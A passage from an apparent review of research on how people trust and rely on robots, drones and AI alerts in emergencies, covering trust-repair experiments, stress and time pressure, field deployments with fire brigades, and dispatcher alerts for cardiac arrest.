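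In her first experiment, 66 people, mostly students, walked back to base through a virtual landscape with a four-legged robot that warned them of enemies. The first warning was correct. The second time, the robot reported no enemies and advised them to move on, but they ran into one. The robot then said its advice had been wrong. For some participants, it added nothing more. For others, it also apologized, explained that it had misclassified the enemy, who had been carrying an ally's weapon, or did both.

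Average trust on a seven-point scale fell from 5.06 to 4.01 after the failure and rose to 4.44 after the message. When Kox looked at the four groups separately, only the group that heard both the regret and the explanation showed a clearly significant recovery. The recovery after regret alone was close to significant, and an explanation alone had no detectable effect.

Before the message, the people who were about to hear both an apology and an explanation had already lost more trust than the groups that would hear only one, so they had more room to recover. They also ended with less trust than the people who heard neither. Kox acknowledges that this makes the result ambiguous. It could partly reflect the tendency of unusually low ratings to drift back towards the average.

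The message also made no detectable difference to how willing people said they were to take the robot's next advice. Their willingness fell from 6.09 out of 7 before the failure to 4.43 after it, whichever message they had heard. These ratings recorded what participants said they would do rather than what they did, because they did not have to take shelter when they returned to the game.

Kox ran a second experiment with 64 civilians and 65 military personnel, who watched videos of a house search in which a drone failed to warn of a danger. An apology that combined regret with an explanation helped trust recover among the civilians, but not among the military participants. Firefighters may respond differently from either group, but the result is a reason not to assume that what works on students will work on people who train for dangerous missions.

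### Restored trust can be wrong

Experiments on trust repair usually count a return to the earlier level of trust as success. Kox points out that this makes sense when people have lost trust in a trustworthy machine, but that in other cases losing trust is a useful response to poor performance. Whether trust should be restored therefore depends on how well the function works in the conditions at hand, and an apology does not improve how well it works.

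If a searcher's trust in her detector is 0.72 after it misses somebody, an apology that raises her trust to 0.87 can make it more or less accurate. The apology helps if the detector finds 95% of people in these conditions, because she was expecting too little of it. If it finds only half of them because of the smoke, she was already expecting too much, and the apology makes her error worse.

An explanation can do more if it tells her when the failure is likely to happen again. The robot in Kox's first experiment named a specific circumstance, an enemy with an allied weapon. A detector might report that it missed a man because a blanket covered him. The searcher could then check beds by hand and keep using the detector in corridors, so her trust would fall only where the detector was likely to fail. Neither Kox nor Webb and colleagues tested whether people use explanations in this way. Some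 of Kox's participants said the explanation made them uneasy because it showed that the robot was working at the edge of its abilities. Their unease was a disappointing result for trust repair, but it was justified if the robot really was at its limits.

The explanation must also be true. Webb and colleagues' robot really was helping somebody, so players had good reason to forgive it. But they could not see the evacuation, so they might have forgiven the robot just as readily if its excuse had been invented.

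Accurate reports of failure can raise trust. In *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration*, correct spoken feedback from a robot increased people's trust when the robot was failing at its task, but made no detectable difference when it was working reliably. Most participants said the feedback had served as a warning. A person can reasonably trust a robot's warnings more and its work less, but a single rating of trust in the robot cannot separate the two. The same problem arises with displays that show a function's confidence level before it fails.

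### When nobody says whether the function was right

In most of these experiments, people soon learned of the failure because RescueBot admitted its mistake or an enemy appeared. Guo and Yang also assume in their model that the operator learns at once whether the function succeeded. Responders often learn the outcome late or never, so it matters how much they would gain from being told it.

Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, tested the effect of feedback on 80 people recruited online. They reused the blue-or-orange task of Holland and colleagues, again with an aid whose reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. This time, participants saw the correct answer after each of the 300 trials.

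Their trust still did not follow the aid's reliability. The group that started with a reliable aid trusted it more throughout, even after it had become the less reliable of the two, and neither group's trust changed detectably from block to block. The published statistics suggest that the analysis treated repeated ratings from one person as independent, which would make the difference between the groups look more certain than it is.

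Guo and Yang's model adds up right and wrong recommendations. By the end of this experiment, both groups had seen about 225 right and 75 wrong, but in opposite orders. The model therefore predicts that two people with the same starting values and weights would finish with the same trust, whichever group they were in. A lasting first impression would contradict that prediction. If early experience counts for more, as this experiment suggests, a crew that first uses a detector in a clean training hall may go on trusting it too much in smoke.

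Participants' accuracy rose and fell with the aid's reliability, more strongly in the group that started with a reliable aid. This could have happened even if they didn't notice the changes, because someone who accepts every recommendation is right exactly as often as the aid. Holland and Neyedli themselves suspect complacency.

The experiment and earlier work give little reason to expect that feedback alone will calibrate trust. In an earlier experiment without feedback, Holland and colleagues found no change in trust in either group. They also describe a similar experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues in which trust fell in both groups, even the one whose aid was improving. However, in all three experiments the aid's reliability changed in small steps, and nothing in the blue and orange squares indicated why it was getting better or worse. A searcher can see smoke, and if she knows how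 it affects the detector, she can adjust before the detector fails instead of inferring the change from a string of errors.

Without that knowledge or any feedback, her experience may mislead her. Suppose that after the miss she searches 20 rooms in a real building, the detector stays silent in all of them, and nobody is found there later. If she counts each silence as a success, her trust climbs from 0.72 back to 0.87, as in the table. But if the rooms were empty, she has learned only that the detector raises few false alarms, not how often it finds people.

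Crews check a victim detector's alarms but rarely search where it gives none, so a responder may over time learn to doubt its alarms and trust it when it finds no one, even if missed victims are more dangerous than false alarms. To correct this, someone has to tell her about the people it missed, for example by reporting where crews later found victims, or by hiding dummies in a drill and showing her afterwards which ones it failed to mark.

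## What stress and time pressure do to reliance

At a real incident, a searcher may have to judge a detector's output while an alarm sounds, the radio interrupts her and a colleague is still inside the building. Experiments have found that stress and time pressure can either increase or decrease reliance. The searcher might follow the detector more than she would in a quiet room because she has no time to question it, or less because she knows somebody could die if it is wrong.

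### Two opposed predictions

People under acute stress tend to notice and deliberate less. Butler, Bowers and colleagues (2023), in *Decision Making Within and Outside Standard Operating Procedures*, describe laboratory research in which stress or stress hormones shifted people from deliberate choices towards rules and habits. They see a paradox in fire service guidance, which lets firefighters depart from standard procedures when a situation is unprecedented and lives are at risk. Those conditions also tend to cause the stress that makes people fall back on procedure.

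On this account, a searcher who is used to accepting the detector's "clear" reading will keep accepting it even when smoke should make her doubt it. Checking also takes effort that she may not be able to spare. But stress should strengthen whatever habits responders already have, so a crew that has always drilled searching rooms by hand might ignore the detector instead.

Danger could have the opposite effect if people recognise it. Someone who believes a mistake would have serious consequences has more reason to watch the machine closely and take over early.

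Either response can be sensible. In the earlier example of drone photographs taken in smoke, a second look at a "clear" tile took the searcher 10 seconds and had an expected benefit worth 15. If a deadline means that other tiles will go unseen, those 10 seconds count as 20, and she should move on. If a fire is also spreading towards the area in the "clear" tile, so that missing somebody there is twice as bad, the benefit rises to 30 seconds and she should look again. She is weighing her options in both cases, but acute stress may stop her from considering a second look at all.

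Experiments often mix four distinct influences. Time pressure is a shortage of time for the task. Workload is how much the task demands of a person, and it can be high without a deadline. Perceived risk is a belief about how likely and how severe harm would be. Acute stress is a state of body and mind that any of the other three can bring on. A searcher with 500 tiles to review before dark has a deadline and a heavy workload but may feel calm, while a commander who has lost radio contact with a crew may be under severe stress with little to do except wait.

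### Following a robot through smoke

The best-known evidence that people follow machines too readily in an emergency comes from the Georgia Institute of Technology. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot steered remotely by an experimenter led each participant to a meeting room. For some participants, it first went round in circles in a nearby room. While the participant read an article and filled in a survey, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off the fire alarm. Outside the door, the robot was pointing in a different direction from both the way the participant had come in and the emergency exit sign.

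All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had watched it perform badly a few minutes earlier. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) gives a larger count, which appears to include follow-up trials with other kinds of failure. Of 29 people who had seen the robot fail, 27 followed it or stood by it, as did all 13 who had seen it work properly. When asked afterwards, 81% said that following the robot meant they trusted it. Wagner and colleagues suspect that these people inferred their answer from what they had just done.

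Most participants had noticed the robot's earlier mistake, so missing it does not explain why people followed the robot. According to CBS News, the researchers believed that people saw the robot as an authority figure. Many participants said they had not noticed the exit sign and had looked almost only at the robot. Stress that narrowed their attention would have this effect, but a robot pointing down a corridor might hold a calm person's attention too. Every participant encountered the smoke and the alarm, so the experiment cannot show whether fewer would have followed the robot without them.

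The participants also may not have felt much stress. Some said they saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger, and several dismissed the risk as part of the experiment. If they felt safe, they had little to lose by following the robot, and their behaviour is better evidence of politeness or curiosity than of how people act in emergencies.

The participants were also evacuees, who could not take control of the robot and had only their own sense of direction to check its instructions against. A robot pilot has controls, a camera feed and training, and a commander can send someone to look. The nearly universal obedience in that corridor is therefore weak evidence of how often a trained operator would accept a wrong output.

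### The same choice on a screen

In online experiments, the same research team found that simulated danger made people more cautious. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (2017), Robinette, Howard and Wagner asked people to find their way out of two virtual mazes. Before each maze, participants chose whether to use a robot guide. The robot either went straight to the exit, took a long detour or stopped in the wrong corner, and its performance was the same in both mazes.

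In one version, 106 people could earn a $1 bonus, which began to shrink after 30 seconds. In the other, the researchers asked 129 people to act as they would in a real emergency and told them they would survive only if they got out in time. The second and third rows of the table cover only people who had used the robot in the first maze.

| | Bonus at stake | "Survival" at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the robot for the first maze | 84.9% | 69.8% |
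| Chose it again after good guidance | 83% | 97% |
| Chose it again after poor guidance | 70% | about 50% |

When survival was at stake, people were warier of an unknown robot and more willing to abandon one that had failed them. Many explained that they did not want to trust a machine with their lives. Reported trust fell by 53% after poor guidance in both versions, but many people in the bonus version kept using a robot they said they no longer trusted. Some were curious, and others thought any help was better than none.

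Both versions had a running clock, so time pressure alone can't account for the difference. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the researchers ran the versions as separate experiments and, in the emergency version, also gave the robot waving arms and signs identifying it as an evacuation guide.

Wagner and colleagues describe another virtual experiment, closer to the one in the corridor. A robot got lost on the way to a meeting room, an emergency followed, and the robot offered to lead the participant out. Far fewer people accepted than when it had gone straight to the room. In the corridor experiment, people followed the robot through a smoky building after a similar sequence of events.

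One possible reason is that the software asked people whether they wanted the robot's guidance, but nobody asked them in the corridor. Wagner and colleagues doubt that the corridor experiment tested trust, because people who missed the exit sign may not have realised that they had a choice. If they are right, danger makes people cautious only when they see that they have a choice. A tablet that marks a bedroom as clear is more like the corridor than the maze, because the commander has to think of the alternative herself.

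### Drivers in heavy rain

In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) tested how risk affects people who can take over from the machine. They put 40 drivers in a simulated car that kept its lane and speed by itself. The drivers could watch online videos on a tablet but remained responsible for safety. Each drive lasted about 15 minutes, and the researchers asked the drivers eight times how much they trusted the system at that moment.

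The first drive was in sunshine. On the second, it rained heavily, visibility was poor and the car drifted slightly towards the lane marking four times. The researchers also told drivers that half of their payment depended on how well this drive went, although everyone received the full amount.

| Average per drive | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Times the driver took over | 1.32 | 3.32 |
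| Share of time spent looking at the video | 42% | 27% |

All three measures changed in the direction the second prediction implies, and the differences were large. Earlier research was less consistent. Ebinger and colleagues cite one experiment in which people relied less on automated suggestions when errors cost more, and another in which people followed navigation advice just as much in riskier situations.

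The drivers may have been responding to more than danger. The car drifted towards the lane marking, which is worse driving, so they had good reason to trust it less even in good weather. Because the rain, the drifting and the money were all part of the same drive, nobody can tell which of them mattered. Everyone also did the low-risk drive first. Ebinger and colleagues argue that this should have worked against their result, since trust usually grows with use.

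Checking was also easy for these drivers, who only had to look up from a video. A searcher already watching two screens and listening to a radio lacks that spare attention, so the same worry might not lead her to check anything.

On a third drive, the car swerved into the next lane twice, for about 20 seconds each time. Trust fell by about a third after the first swerve, whether it came early or late in the drive. In the group with the early failure, trust was already rising ten seconds after the second swerve ended, and it then recovered fully. Drivers also watched the road more after the failure, then went back to their videos. Trust also recovered in many of the experiments on repair, but here nobody apologised or explained anything, and the drivers' only evidence that the fault had gone was a few minutes of uneventful driving.

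### Working against the clock

Several recent experiments have found that people rely more on a machine when they are short of time. However, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) describes earlier results as conflicting, with some studies reporting less reliance in time-critical situations.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared how far 28 participants in a pathology experiment followed an AI system's advice with and without time pressure. It measured the weight of advice, which is roughly how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the system's estimate, on a scale from 0 (no movement) to 1 (full adoption). The weight rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure, a statistically significant but small increase. If someone's first estimate were 40 and the system's were 60, the final answer would be about 49.6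 without time pressure and 50.8 with it. People with more clinical experience gave the advice less weight, which suggests that results from novices may overstate how far experienced responders would follow AI advice.

A related experiment, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), found that time pressure weakened people's tendency to accept advice more readily when it is close to what they already think. Under time pressure, participants also became less confident in their decisions and followed the system more. A hurried searcher might therefore be less likely to cling to a wrong first impression, but also less likely to object when the detector contradicts something she has seen correctly.

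Relying more on an aid under time pressure is not necessarily a mistake, because people in a hurry make more errors. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* cites an experiment in which people matched faces with about 60% accuracy when they saw them for 0.2 seconds, and nearly 90% when they had two seconds or more. Suppose an aid with two possible answers is right 80% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the person's. When they disagree, the person is right 69% of the time after two seconds of viewing, but only 27% after 0.2 seconds. She would do better to keep her own answer if she had two seconds, and to switch to the aid's if she had only 0.2.

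This reasoning fails if the cause of the hurry also makes the aid less accurate. In a burning building, smoke shortens the time available and obscures the camera's view. If the aid's accuracy falls to 50% while hers is 60%, she is right in 60% of their disagreements and should go back to trusting her own judgment, however rushed she is. The danger is that responders learn to rely on a function when time is short, which is also when it works worst.

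Time pressure can also change which errors people make. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, accuracy fell from 90.4% under low time pressure to 83.7% under high time pressure. Missed targets rose by 9.4 percentage points and false alarms by 4.0. An automated aid did not make up for this. Averaged over both levels of time pressure, people were slightly less accurate with the aid (86.3%) than without it (88.3%). A search team that expects a detector to compensate for a rushed review should test that assumption, because misses increased most and a miss can leave a victim behind.

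A hard task can make people rely more on automation even when they are neither rushed nor frightened. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people asked for automated help more often on difficult tasks and were more influenced by it. An operator who follows the detector more in smoke may therefore be doing so because the thermal image is blurred and harder to read, rather than because of stress or time pressure.

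### Commanders and an air-supply monitor

Few of these participants had ever led a crew into a fire. In *Integrating Firefighters' Individual Physical State in Enhanced Automated Respiratory Protection Monitoring*, Koenczoel, Huber and colleagues (2026) instead tested 63 active incident commanders from professional and volunteer fire departments in virtual reality, and analysed data from 60 of them.

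Each commander sent a crew with breathing apparatus into a building with a basement fire to look for a missing person. One group of commanders had a standard control board, which shows how long the crew has been inside and the pressure in each air cylinder. The other had an automated version that also showed each wearer's physical strain on a scale from green to red. In real use, software would calculate the strain from the heart's electrical signal, but the researchers simulated it. In the easier scenario, the crew rescued the missing person without help. In the harder one, the commander received a Mayday call from the crew and lost contact with them before they got themselves out.

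Afterwards, the commanders rated their workload on a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. The average was 38.5 in the easier scenario and 46.9 in the harder one. The automated monitor lowered workload when the rescue went smoothly and raised it when the crew had an accident, so it made no difference over both scenarios together. Commanders with the standard board reported about the same workload in both scenarios.

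Koenczoel and colleagues suggest that the additional information came when commanders already had a lot to process. Its meaning may have mattered as much as its amount, since a strain reading is more alarming when the person wearing the sensor has just called for help. The harder scenario therefore combined workload with acute stress. All the commanders in the automated group were also using the extended display for the first time, and practice might reduce the extra load.

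The published results cover workload, not reliance, so they cannot show which prediction is right for commanders. An overloaded commander might act on the colour of the strain scale without comparing it with the cylinder pressure, or might stop looking at the display. A higher workload could be worthwhile if the monitor led commanders to withdraw a crew sooner.

### Which prediction holds at an incident

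People seem to follow a machine more when they are short of time, find the task hard or do not notice that they have an alternative. They seem to follow it less when they recognise a danger, know that they can refuse and have enough attention left to check. A fire can put an operator in both situations at once, because she may see good reason to look again but have no time to do it. None of the experiments above varied the deadline and the danger separately within one task, so we cannot tell from them which influence is stronger. Her trust might well fall while her reliance stays the same, as happened to many people in the bonus version of the maze.

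Laboratories can reproduce time pressure much better than danger. A ten-second limit is the same length in a laboratory as at an incident, so the findings on time pressure probably carry over to incidents fairly well, at least for work on a screen. *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023) points out that a sham emergency must convince participants, satisfy an ethics board and not hurt anyone by accident.

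Holbrook and colleagues use a virtual building in which a gunman attacks. Before the attack, a robot makes two obvious navigation errors, and participants learn that they may go anywhere and leave by any exit. This addresses the objection that people in the smoky corridor did not know they had a choice. In a comparison condition, the robot switches itself off so the researchers can see what people do without its advice. The researchers are also adding a suit that electrically stimulates the muscles and skin so that a simulated injury hurts. They report that participants take the crisis seriously, but these participants are evacuees with no duty to anyone else in the building.

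Training may also change the response, as the difference between Kox's civilian and military participants suggests. A fire service could learn how its own crews respond by running the same search drill with and without a deadline, and with and without a simulated Mayday, and recording how often they re-check a "clear". The drill would not reproduce the fear of losing a real colleague, but it would separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of alarm.

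## What responders do with robots and drones in the field

Experiments can vary the stress on an operator, but only real missions show which functions a team switches on in a burned-out building or a flooded town. Some of the most detailed accounts come from the German Rescue Robotics Center's task force, which deploys with the Dortmund fire brigade. *Lessons from robot-assisted disaster response deployments by the German Rescue Robotics Center* (Surmann, Daun and colleagues, 2024) describes three of its missions. The task force includes firefighters, but researchers have so far operated the robots because the fire brigade has not yet been trained on many of the prototypes. The missions therefore show how far experts rely on functions they know well, and how far commanders act on what those experts send them.

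### A factory, a flooded town and an apartment block

In February 2021, a metalworking factory in Berlin burned for more than 12 hours and released hazardous substances. Eleven days after the fire began, the police asked for help with their investigation because people were banned from entering the hall. Between 10 and 30 centimetres of possibly contaminated water covered the floor, which ruled out ground robots. A team flew a commercial drone back and forth above the roof, computed a 3D model from its photographs and measured the openings on the model to see where a drone could get in.

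The drone the team sent inside could point its camera forwards and down but not up, so its pilot could not see the way out, and a second drone hovered above the opening. The first drone took panoramic pictures of the hall automatically, and the second pilot guided it back out. The fire had bent the metal around some openings so badly that no drone could pass, so the team lowered a panoramic camera in on a 1.5-metre rope hung from a drone. They automated the picture-taking but kept people in control at the narrow openings, where a collision was most likely. Surmann and colleagues concluded that fire services need sturdier drones with all-round cameras and have to practise such flights repeatedly.

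The second mission, in July 2021, was more urgent. Floods had washed away houses in Erftstadt, and many people were missing. For two days, the team used drones to monitor the edge where the ground was breaking away, to protect the crews searching buildings behind it. The team also computed elevation profiles on consecutive days and found that the water had dropped by about 40 centimetres. With less water pressing against it, the edge was more likely to collapse, and the emergency services pulled their crews back by 100 metres.

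That withdrawal is the clearest example of reliance in the three missions. Acting on a false warning would have delayed the search of the houses near the edge, but ignoring a correct one could have killed the searchers. The commanders relied on people as well as software, though, because researchers had compared the profiles and explained what the drop in water meant.

The ground robot and the larger drone went unused in Erftstadt. Surmann and colleagues say this was because the responders on site were new to robots and did not know how to use them. The mission commander could not tell whether a robot would help or only get in the way. Even the drone flights took place largely because the researchers suggested them.

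In February 2022, a storm-driven fire burned out 39 apartments in a residential block in Essen. Nobody was missing according to the count of occupants, but the damage was too severe for people to go in and check. On the first day, a team flew small drones with 360-degree cameras through the upper floors, where the stairs were gone. One flight of four and a half minutes covered five apartments. On the second day, a tracked ground robot took about 165 minutes to inspect four apartments near the presumed origin of the fire.

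Two displays helped the robot's operator. One placed a 3D model of the robot in a laser map of its surroundings, so the operator could judge precisely how close it was to a wall. The other turned the picture from an all-round camera into ordinary camera views. Both needed Wi-Fi, and the team estimated that the connection inside the concrete building was good enough about 70% of the time. When it failed, the operator could still drive the robot over a stronger second radio link, but safe driving was harder without the displays. For work on the second floor, a drone outside the building gave the operator an extra view.

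The team steered the robot manually and never switched on waypoint navigation. They doubted that the robot's control system would cope with loose ground, and its tracks did tend to dig in on curves. The operators came from the research groups that develop the robot, so their choice was not due to inexperience or a general dislike of technology.

Only the Erftstadt mission involved a search for missing people. In Berlin and for most of the work in Essen, the aim was to find out how a fire had started or spread, so the operators had time to think. The missions are therefore weak evidence about reliance under the kind of pressure the stress experiments tried to create.

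### Firefighters at the controls

Two European projects, NIFTi and TRADR, tested robots with fire brigades and sent teams to Italy after the earthquakes in Mirandola in 2012 and Amatrice in 2016. Their trials are an obvious place to look for data on how often firefighters choose autonomy over teleoperation.

In *Establishing Human Situation Awareness Using a Multi-Modal Operator Control Unit*, Larochelle, Kruijff and colleagues describe a NIFTi trial in Dortmund in January 2011. After practising for 30 to 60 minutes each, three firefighters used a robot to explore a staged tunnel accident containing 15 objects, including cars, dummies and containers. They could steer by hand, give spoken commands or click on a destination. The robot's level of autonomy changed with the kind of command, so they didn't have to select a mode.

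The robot was moving for 62%, 47% and 52% of the three runs. Larochelle and colleagues do not divide that time between manual and automatic driving, so the trial does not show how often the firefighters chose autonomy. Even that breakdown would not have revealed their preferences, because the path planner had trouble with the cluttered scene and they had to steer by hand. A high share of manual driving might only have reflected how often the planner failed.

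Larochelle and colleagues estimate that steering by hand and looking for a route took up 8 to 10 minutes of each run, which left only 2 to 5 minutes for examining the scene. The firefighters found 5, 8 and 11 of the 15 objects, and none found more than two of the five dummies. A better planner would have solved only part of the problem, because the robot's cameras were only 50 centimetres off the ground, which made it hard to see into the cars, and technical problems cut two of the runs short.

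Surmann and colleagues' brief account of TRADR's work in Amatrice does not give a split either. Robots there supplied detailed 3D models of two damaged churches so that engineers could plan how to shore them up. As in the Center's missions, researchers joined the responders on site. Even in the Center's twice-yearly joint exercises, firefighters command the mission while developers pilot the robots, so the exercises can show whether a firefighter sends a robot in, but not whether she would let it drive itself.

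### What is autonomous in newer systems

Fire services also use drones without a research team beside them. Vertical, an aviation magazine, reports that the US Forest Service uses small drones to scout for hotspots and larger ones to drop ignition spheres, which burn out areas that are hard to reach. Using drones for these tasks keeps aircrews out of danger, and neither task requires the drone to make decisions about the fire. As of 2024, small drones at wildland fires still needed a team of operators, though there were plans for one person to supervise several aircraft. The magazine also mentions a demonstration of autonomous aerial firefighting by the companies Sikorsky and Rain in California in May 2025.

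Developers sometimes leave autonomy out on purpose. FFG, Austria's research funding agency, describes a remote-controlled walking robot that searches for hazardous substances with measuring devices already common in fire services. Its developers limited it to this one task to make it sturdy and easy to use. Fire crews tried it in two large exercises as part of a hazardous-materials unit, with results that FFG calls extremely promising. The project's final report, the Bundesministerium für Finanzen's *Spürroboter Ergebnisbericht*, notes that robots of this kind are rarely ready for real missions. Because the developers chose remote control, a crew's use of it doesn't show whether the crew trusts autonomy.

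Other projects automate the flow of information more than the flying. DLR's *KoPa 45 ADELE Schlussbericht* describes a German trial that connected a fire-service drone to control-centre software. Previously, the fire service could not get an aerial view before its crews arrived. Such a link lets people see the scene earlier, but someone still has to interpret the video.

### What firefighters say they want from drones

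*Firefighters' Perceptions on Collaboration and Interaction with Autonomous Drones* (Li, Katsiuba and colleagues, 2024) presents a drone system that communicates with firefighters through lights, sounds and a screen, and can point out victims with a beam of light. Li and colleagues tested it in two field trials and interviewed the people involved.

The firefighters accepted the visual signals but found that spoken instructions and the screen could give them too much information at once. Li and colleagues expect autonomous drones to move firefighters towards supervising and making decisions, which would also change the training they need. People highly valued the drones' live view of the scene but had concerns about trust and ease of use.

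However, what people say about a drone in an interview doesn't show whether they would rely on it at a fire. Interviews are better evidence about lights and sounds, which a firefighter can judge on the spot, than about autonomous flight. A crew that is happy to work with a drone while it flies well might feel differently once it hovers in front of a blocked corridor or hits an obstacle.

Boonyard, Jouffrais and colleagues (2025) report in *Navigating Partial Automation in Firefighting with Drones* that Thai firefighters strongly preferred hearing from a dedicated drone pilot to relying only on the drone's own messages. A coordinator explained that when an automatic alert was ambiguous, the team waited for the pilot to confirm it before acting. One firefighter worried that an automated audio message would leave out important context.

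Boonyard and colleagues attribute this preference to a lack of trust, but the content of the messages could also explain it. A pilot can say that the hot spot is probably a car engine and that he is turning the drone to check. An alert that reads only "heat source detected" is less useful, even if the detector is never wrong. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving crews identical messages and varying only whether the crews believe a person or a program wrote them.

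When a commander asks for a pilot, someone still has to judge how far to rely on the alert, and that job passes to the pilot. The commander gets a second opinion only if he looks at the thermal image himself. If he is busy flying and just reads out the alert, she gets the same information, but it sounds more convincing coming from a person.

Austrian researchers tried delegating much more to machines in the KI-SecAssist project, whose partners included the Graz fire brigade. According to FFG, the project's software ranks tasks, creates new ones as the situation changes and assigns them to drones and ground robots to carry out on their own. JOANNEUM RESEARCH, a research company in Graz, contributed software that detects people, vehicles and heat sources and adds them to the picture of the situation. Drones and ground robots worked together in a field experiment on a wildfire scenario in mountainous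 terrain, and the firefighters present filled in a usability survey. Their answers suggested that such a system could be useful, and that its reliability, safety and controllability would affect whether crews accepted it.

Raffelsberger, Hayat and colleagues asked experts about using several drones to find hot spots after a wildfire, and the experts considered the idea suitable. The team built a system that partly automates the search and took it to a joint exercise. Approval at an exercise is a reason to continue development, but it doesn't show that people will use the system at a fire.

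### When a searcher is right and command disagrees

For *How Can Dog Handlers Help Us Understand the Future of Wilderness Search*, Mott and Williams interviewed three dog handlers about how robots might fit into search teams. One of them, a volunteer in the western United States whom the researchers call Paul, has seen enthusiasm for drones fade. He says a drone works well at a demonstration, but after about five real searches people call it a complete waste. A search dog resembles a detection function in that it senses something the handler can't, and the handler has to judge whether to follow it.

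Another handler, David, described his first mission, a search for two hikers who had climbed the wrong mountain. His dog wanted to leave the assigned area and go up a neighbouring peak, where the men were. David trusted the dog and knew the conditions were good for picking up scent. But the people running the search wanted the team to stay in its area, and David, who was new, did not argue. The hikers got home safely by themselves.

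Paul did argue, radioing command at two in the morning that he was 98% sure his dog was following the missing woman, in the opposite direction to the one witnesses had reported. Command did not believe him and ordered him back, citing safety. The woman had gone the way the dog was heading, and she died before anyone found her.

Both men trusted their dogs, but neither could act on that trust for long. Lee and See point out that people act on their intentions only when circumstances permit, and this applies to the whole chain of command. A drone pilot who is convinced that an alert is real may still have to use a brief radio call to persuade someone who has never seen the detector work.

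We can't infer from these stories how often command is wrong. Three people chose which searches to talk about, and being overruled is more memorable when the dog was right than when it was wrong. Command may also have had good reasons. Calling a searcher off a mountain at night can be the right decision even if the dog is on the trail, because the searcher could die too.

The handlers' trust seems to have the resolution that Lee and See recommend. They expect less of their dogs on hot, dry days, when scent rises out of reach, and more when the air and ground are moist. They learn this partly in double-blind exercises, in which neither the handler nor the tester knows where the hidden person is, so the handler can't pick up hints from the tester and has to decide whether to believe the dog. A fire service could train drone pilots the same way by making sure nobody at the drill knows where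 the dummies are.

Paul suspects that command would have believed a robot without question. If he is right, a pilot who doubts an alert might not be able to persuade the commander to ignore it.

### Does leaving a function off show distrust?

People often explain responders' reluctance to use robots by saying that they don't trust them. The reasons recorded in the field are more varied.

| Where | What people did without | Reported reason |
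|---|---|---|
| Erftstadt | Ground robot and larger drone | Responders had no experience with robots |
| Essen, about 30% of the time | Laser map and computed camera views | Weak Wi-Fi |
| Essen, throughout | Waypoint navigation | Doubts about control on loose ground |
| NIFTi trial in Dortmund | Automatic path planning | Planner could not handle the scene |
| David's search | The dog's lead | Command kept the team in its area |
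| Thai fire service | Acting on unclear alerts alone | Alerts were ambiguous |

Only the doubts about waypoint navigation and the caution about alerts clearly involve a judgement that the function might be wrong or unclear, and both had some basis. The radio problem in Essen resembles the one at the chemical plant, where the Center's partners also could not use their assistance functions. Preparation takes time as well, and for the ground robot's mission in Essen, the team did extensive system checks and travelled to the site the day before. That is acceptable for an investigation, but a crew outside a burning house can't wait that long, even if it trusts the robot.

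Whether the Essen team was right to leave waypoint navigation off depends on a comparison like the one for re-checking a room. Let S be the time the function saves, q the amount by which it raises the chance of losing the robot, and K the time that such a loss would cost. Switching it on is worthwhile when:

S > q × K

Suppose, with invented numbers, that waypoint navigation would save 15 minutes and replacing a stuck robot would take ten hours. The function is then worth using only if it raises the chance of getting stuck by less than 2.5 percentage points. If loose ground raises that chance by 5 points, the expected delay is 30 minutes, and the pilot should steer by hand. On a firm floor, the increase might be half a point and the expected delay 3 minutes, so he should use the function. A pilot who does both is well calibrated, although a log of the mission on loose ground would show only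 that he did not use the automation.

Nobody in Essen knew the value of q. The team was sensible to be cautious because no lives depended on saving a few minutes and people could not safely go in to fetch the robot. But if the function would have managed the rubble, leaving it off was under-reliance, and the team could not learn this from the mission because nobody tried the function. Test runs on similar ground are a safer way to find out.

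The usual explanation, distrust, may still be partly right, because distrust can lie behind the other reasons. A fire chief who thinks robots are toys won't pay for better radios, send her crews to exercises or write robots into the command rules. Years later, her crews will lack training and a signal, and will truthfully give those as their reasons for not using robots. Surmann and colleagues found that commanders who had seen robots at work in joint exercises were more likely to call the task force out. The exercises may have persuaded them, or commanders who already liked robots may have chosen to take part. A service could find out by assigning places at the next exercise at random and comparing later requests from commanders who did and didn't attend.

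Better logs would resolve some of this uncertainty. An operator in Essen who used the displays whenever the Wi-Fi allowed would have used them for about 115 of the 165 minutes. Usage time alone would suggest that the operator chose not to use them 30% of the time, even though the operator never refused them. For each function, a log should record whether it was working, whether the operator knew how to use it and whether command allowed it, as well as whether the operator switched it on.

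In such a log, unjustified distrust would appear as a trained operator steering by hand even though the function is available, permitted and known to work well in those conditions. None of the three German missions includes a documented case of this. But the operators were researchers who worked on such robots, so firefighters might behave differently.

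## What dispatchers, searchers and commanders do with AI alerts and advice

The researchers who steered the German robots knew where their machines tended to fail. Dispatchers and emergency managers usually know much less about the software behind an alert or a damage map, yet they must decide whether to accept, check or ignore its output while people wait for help. Some of the strongest evidence on how they respond comes from dispatch centres, because medical records later show whether an alert was right.

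### Cardiac-arrest alerts in Copenhagen

When somebody's heart stops, a bystander can start chest compressions long before an ambulance arrives, but often only if the dispatcher recognises the arrest and explains what to do. Software at Copenhagen's emergency medical service transcribes each call and estimates, second by second, the likelihood of cardiac arrest. If the estimate passes a threshold, a conspicuous alert appears on the dispatcher's main screen.

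Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested these alerts on real calls between September 2018 and December 2019. Each time the model suspected an arrest, the software randomly showed the alert to the dispatcher or hid it. The dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, handled both kinds of call. They could ignore an alert, but if they heeded it, they had to send an ambulance and a doctor immediately.

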